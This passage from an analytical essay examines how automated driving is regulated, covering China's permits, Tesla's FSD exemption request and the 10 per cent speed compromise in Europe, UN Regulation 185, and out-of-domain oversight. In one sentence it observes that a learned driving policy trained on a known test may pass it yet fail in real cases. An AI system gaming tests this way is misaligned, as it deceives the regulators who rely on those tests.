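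China has so far relied on permits for particular vehicles and roads. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for designated roads, at up to 50 kilometres per hour in Chongqing and 80 in Beijing. The ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that will be more detailed than the UN rules they build on (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). 王 (2026) reported in June, in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, that the text was complete, included standardised test scenarios and was awaiting approval.

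### Tesla's exemption from UN Regulation 171

Tesla's attempt to bring Full Self-Driving (FSD) to Europe shows how a learned system can conflict with detailed rules. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so UN Regulation 171 applies to it. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law lets an authority exempt new technology from existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe.

Tesla argues that FSD is incompatible with Regulation 171 for three reasons. It describes FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving and chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which it considers incompatible with deterministic rules. It also says the regulation prevents the car from performing safe actions it has learned, and makes the system less useful by restricting where and how it works.

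Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself and stop asking the driver to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads, as long as a camera can monitor the driver. The other three would let it start a manoeuvre regardless of the driver's detected state, corner harder than the regulation allows, and exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

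The first ground is weak. A tester can measure how hard a car corners, or check whether it asks before changing lanes, without knowing how it chose its path. An engineer can also cap the speed of a learned policy as easily as that of a hand-written controller. Most of the conflict therefore comes from what Tesla wants the car to do. The second ground is stronger, because requiring a driver's confirmation could delay a sensible manoeuvre. None of the three depends on RL.

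The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of tests. It said the European version is not comparable to the American one (CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*). In Europe an authority also tests each update before release and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The Dutch reported that by June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a rate of up to one such incident per 8 million kilometres, but the figure means little without a definition of "relevant".

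Speeding was the most contentious issue because drivers could tell the car to exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject the function. Sweden's transport administration also wanted it removed, and France raised concerns about speeding and driver attention. Tesla's evidence includes 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This comparison does not show that the traffic's speed was safe for pedestrians.

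Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla reached a compromise with Germany, and that on 3 November RDW approved a cap of 10 per cent above the speed limit. On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, this lowered the permitted maximum from 75 to 55 kilometres per hour. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 75 as at the limit, and 1.21 times as much at 55. The change also answers Tesla's first ground, since a fixed number now limits what the learned system may do.

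Outsiders cannot easily check the rest of the argument. Tesla asked for its European safety file to remain sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). It has published summaries of its studies, but independent researchers would need the underlying data to test for the selection effects it acknowledges.

Eleven other EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval by 19 November. An EU committee may vote on it on 15 December 2026, according to Mannes's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), the twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6 per cent, and adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries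 and 62.4 per cent. Tesla would still need at least one more country, and the countries that already allow the system are not obliged to vote for it. If the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it end too.

### How detailed should the rules be?

Developers have good reasons to object to prescriptive rules. A company that knows the exact test can train for it, so its policy may learn to brake for the standard dummy but not for a child in a carnival costume. A rule written for one design can also block a safer one. Rules are also slow to change. By January 2026 the UN working group had spent five years on its draft, long enough for the design of driving software to change considerably.

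The UN forum accepted much of this reasoning. Its rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (session records, GlobalAutoRegs). Some governments now want to adapt the rules further to AI. In October 2026 Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents are hard to find. The Netherlands suggested an "AI management system", in which authorities would assess how a company handles data, training and model changes rather than approve each update.

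The Dutch proposal would spare regulators from examining every new network, but a company can follow good procedures and still release a flawed update. Updates introduced both Waymo's school-bus fault and the quieter visibility warnings to Tesla drivers that NHTSA has questioned. An authority could leave the training method to the company and still ask for the results of a standing set of tests with every release.

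For known hazards, a rule about the outcome is better than a detailed design rule or a free-form argument. "Do not pass a school bus with its red lights flashing" is clear, easy to check and equally strict for every kind of network. A safety case is more useful for hazards that no rule covers, but it needs a competent reader because the company that writes it knows far more about the system than the authority that approves it.

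### Who checks what happens outside the domain?

A safety case makes its claims for the ODD, and Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume its guarantees hold outside it. The rules therefore focus on whether the car detects that it is leaving the ODD and stops safely.

| Rules | Who checks before use | Evidence about leaving the domain | If a remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The maker certifies its own vehicles | No specific requirement | NHTSA can investigate again, order a further recall or seek penalties |
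| California | Department of Motor Vehicles | Declared limits and the car's reaction at them | Restricted, suspended or revoked permit |
| UN Regulation 185, from 2027 | National approval authority | Safety case and tests, including the fallback | Authority can withdraw approval |
| UK Act, not yet fully in use | Government | Detailed requirements still to come | Fines, ordered changes or suspension |
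| China | Industry ministry | Permits that fix roads and speeds; national standard in preparation | Recall or loss of permission |

Even the UN rules leave gaps. In papers from September and October 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. It also raised questions about what a system should record after it leaves its ODD, and suggested considering new requirements for cars that do not receive the remote support they expect, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. The FIA, the motoring federation, describes the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

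Monitoring in service could reveal problems before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from human driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. Regulators could check whether such measures worsen after an update, but this would not detect a car that drives into a closed lane or a flood while keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

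The flooded taxi is a harder case for all these rules because it never leaves its declared ODD. Only a safety case that compares the ODD with the training distribution would expose the weakness. The development log in AMLAS-RL would contain much of what investigators need to determine whether RL caused an accident, but AMLAS-RL is a research method, and companies don't have to use it.
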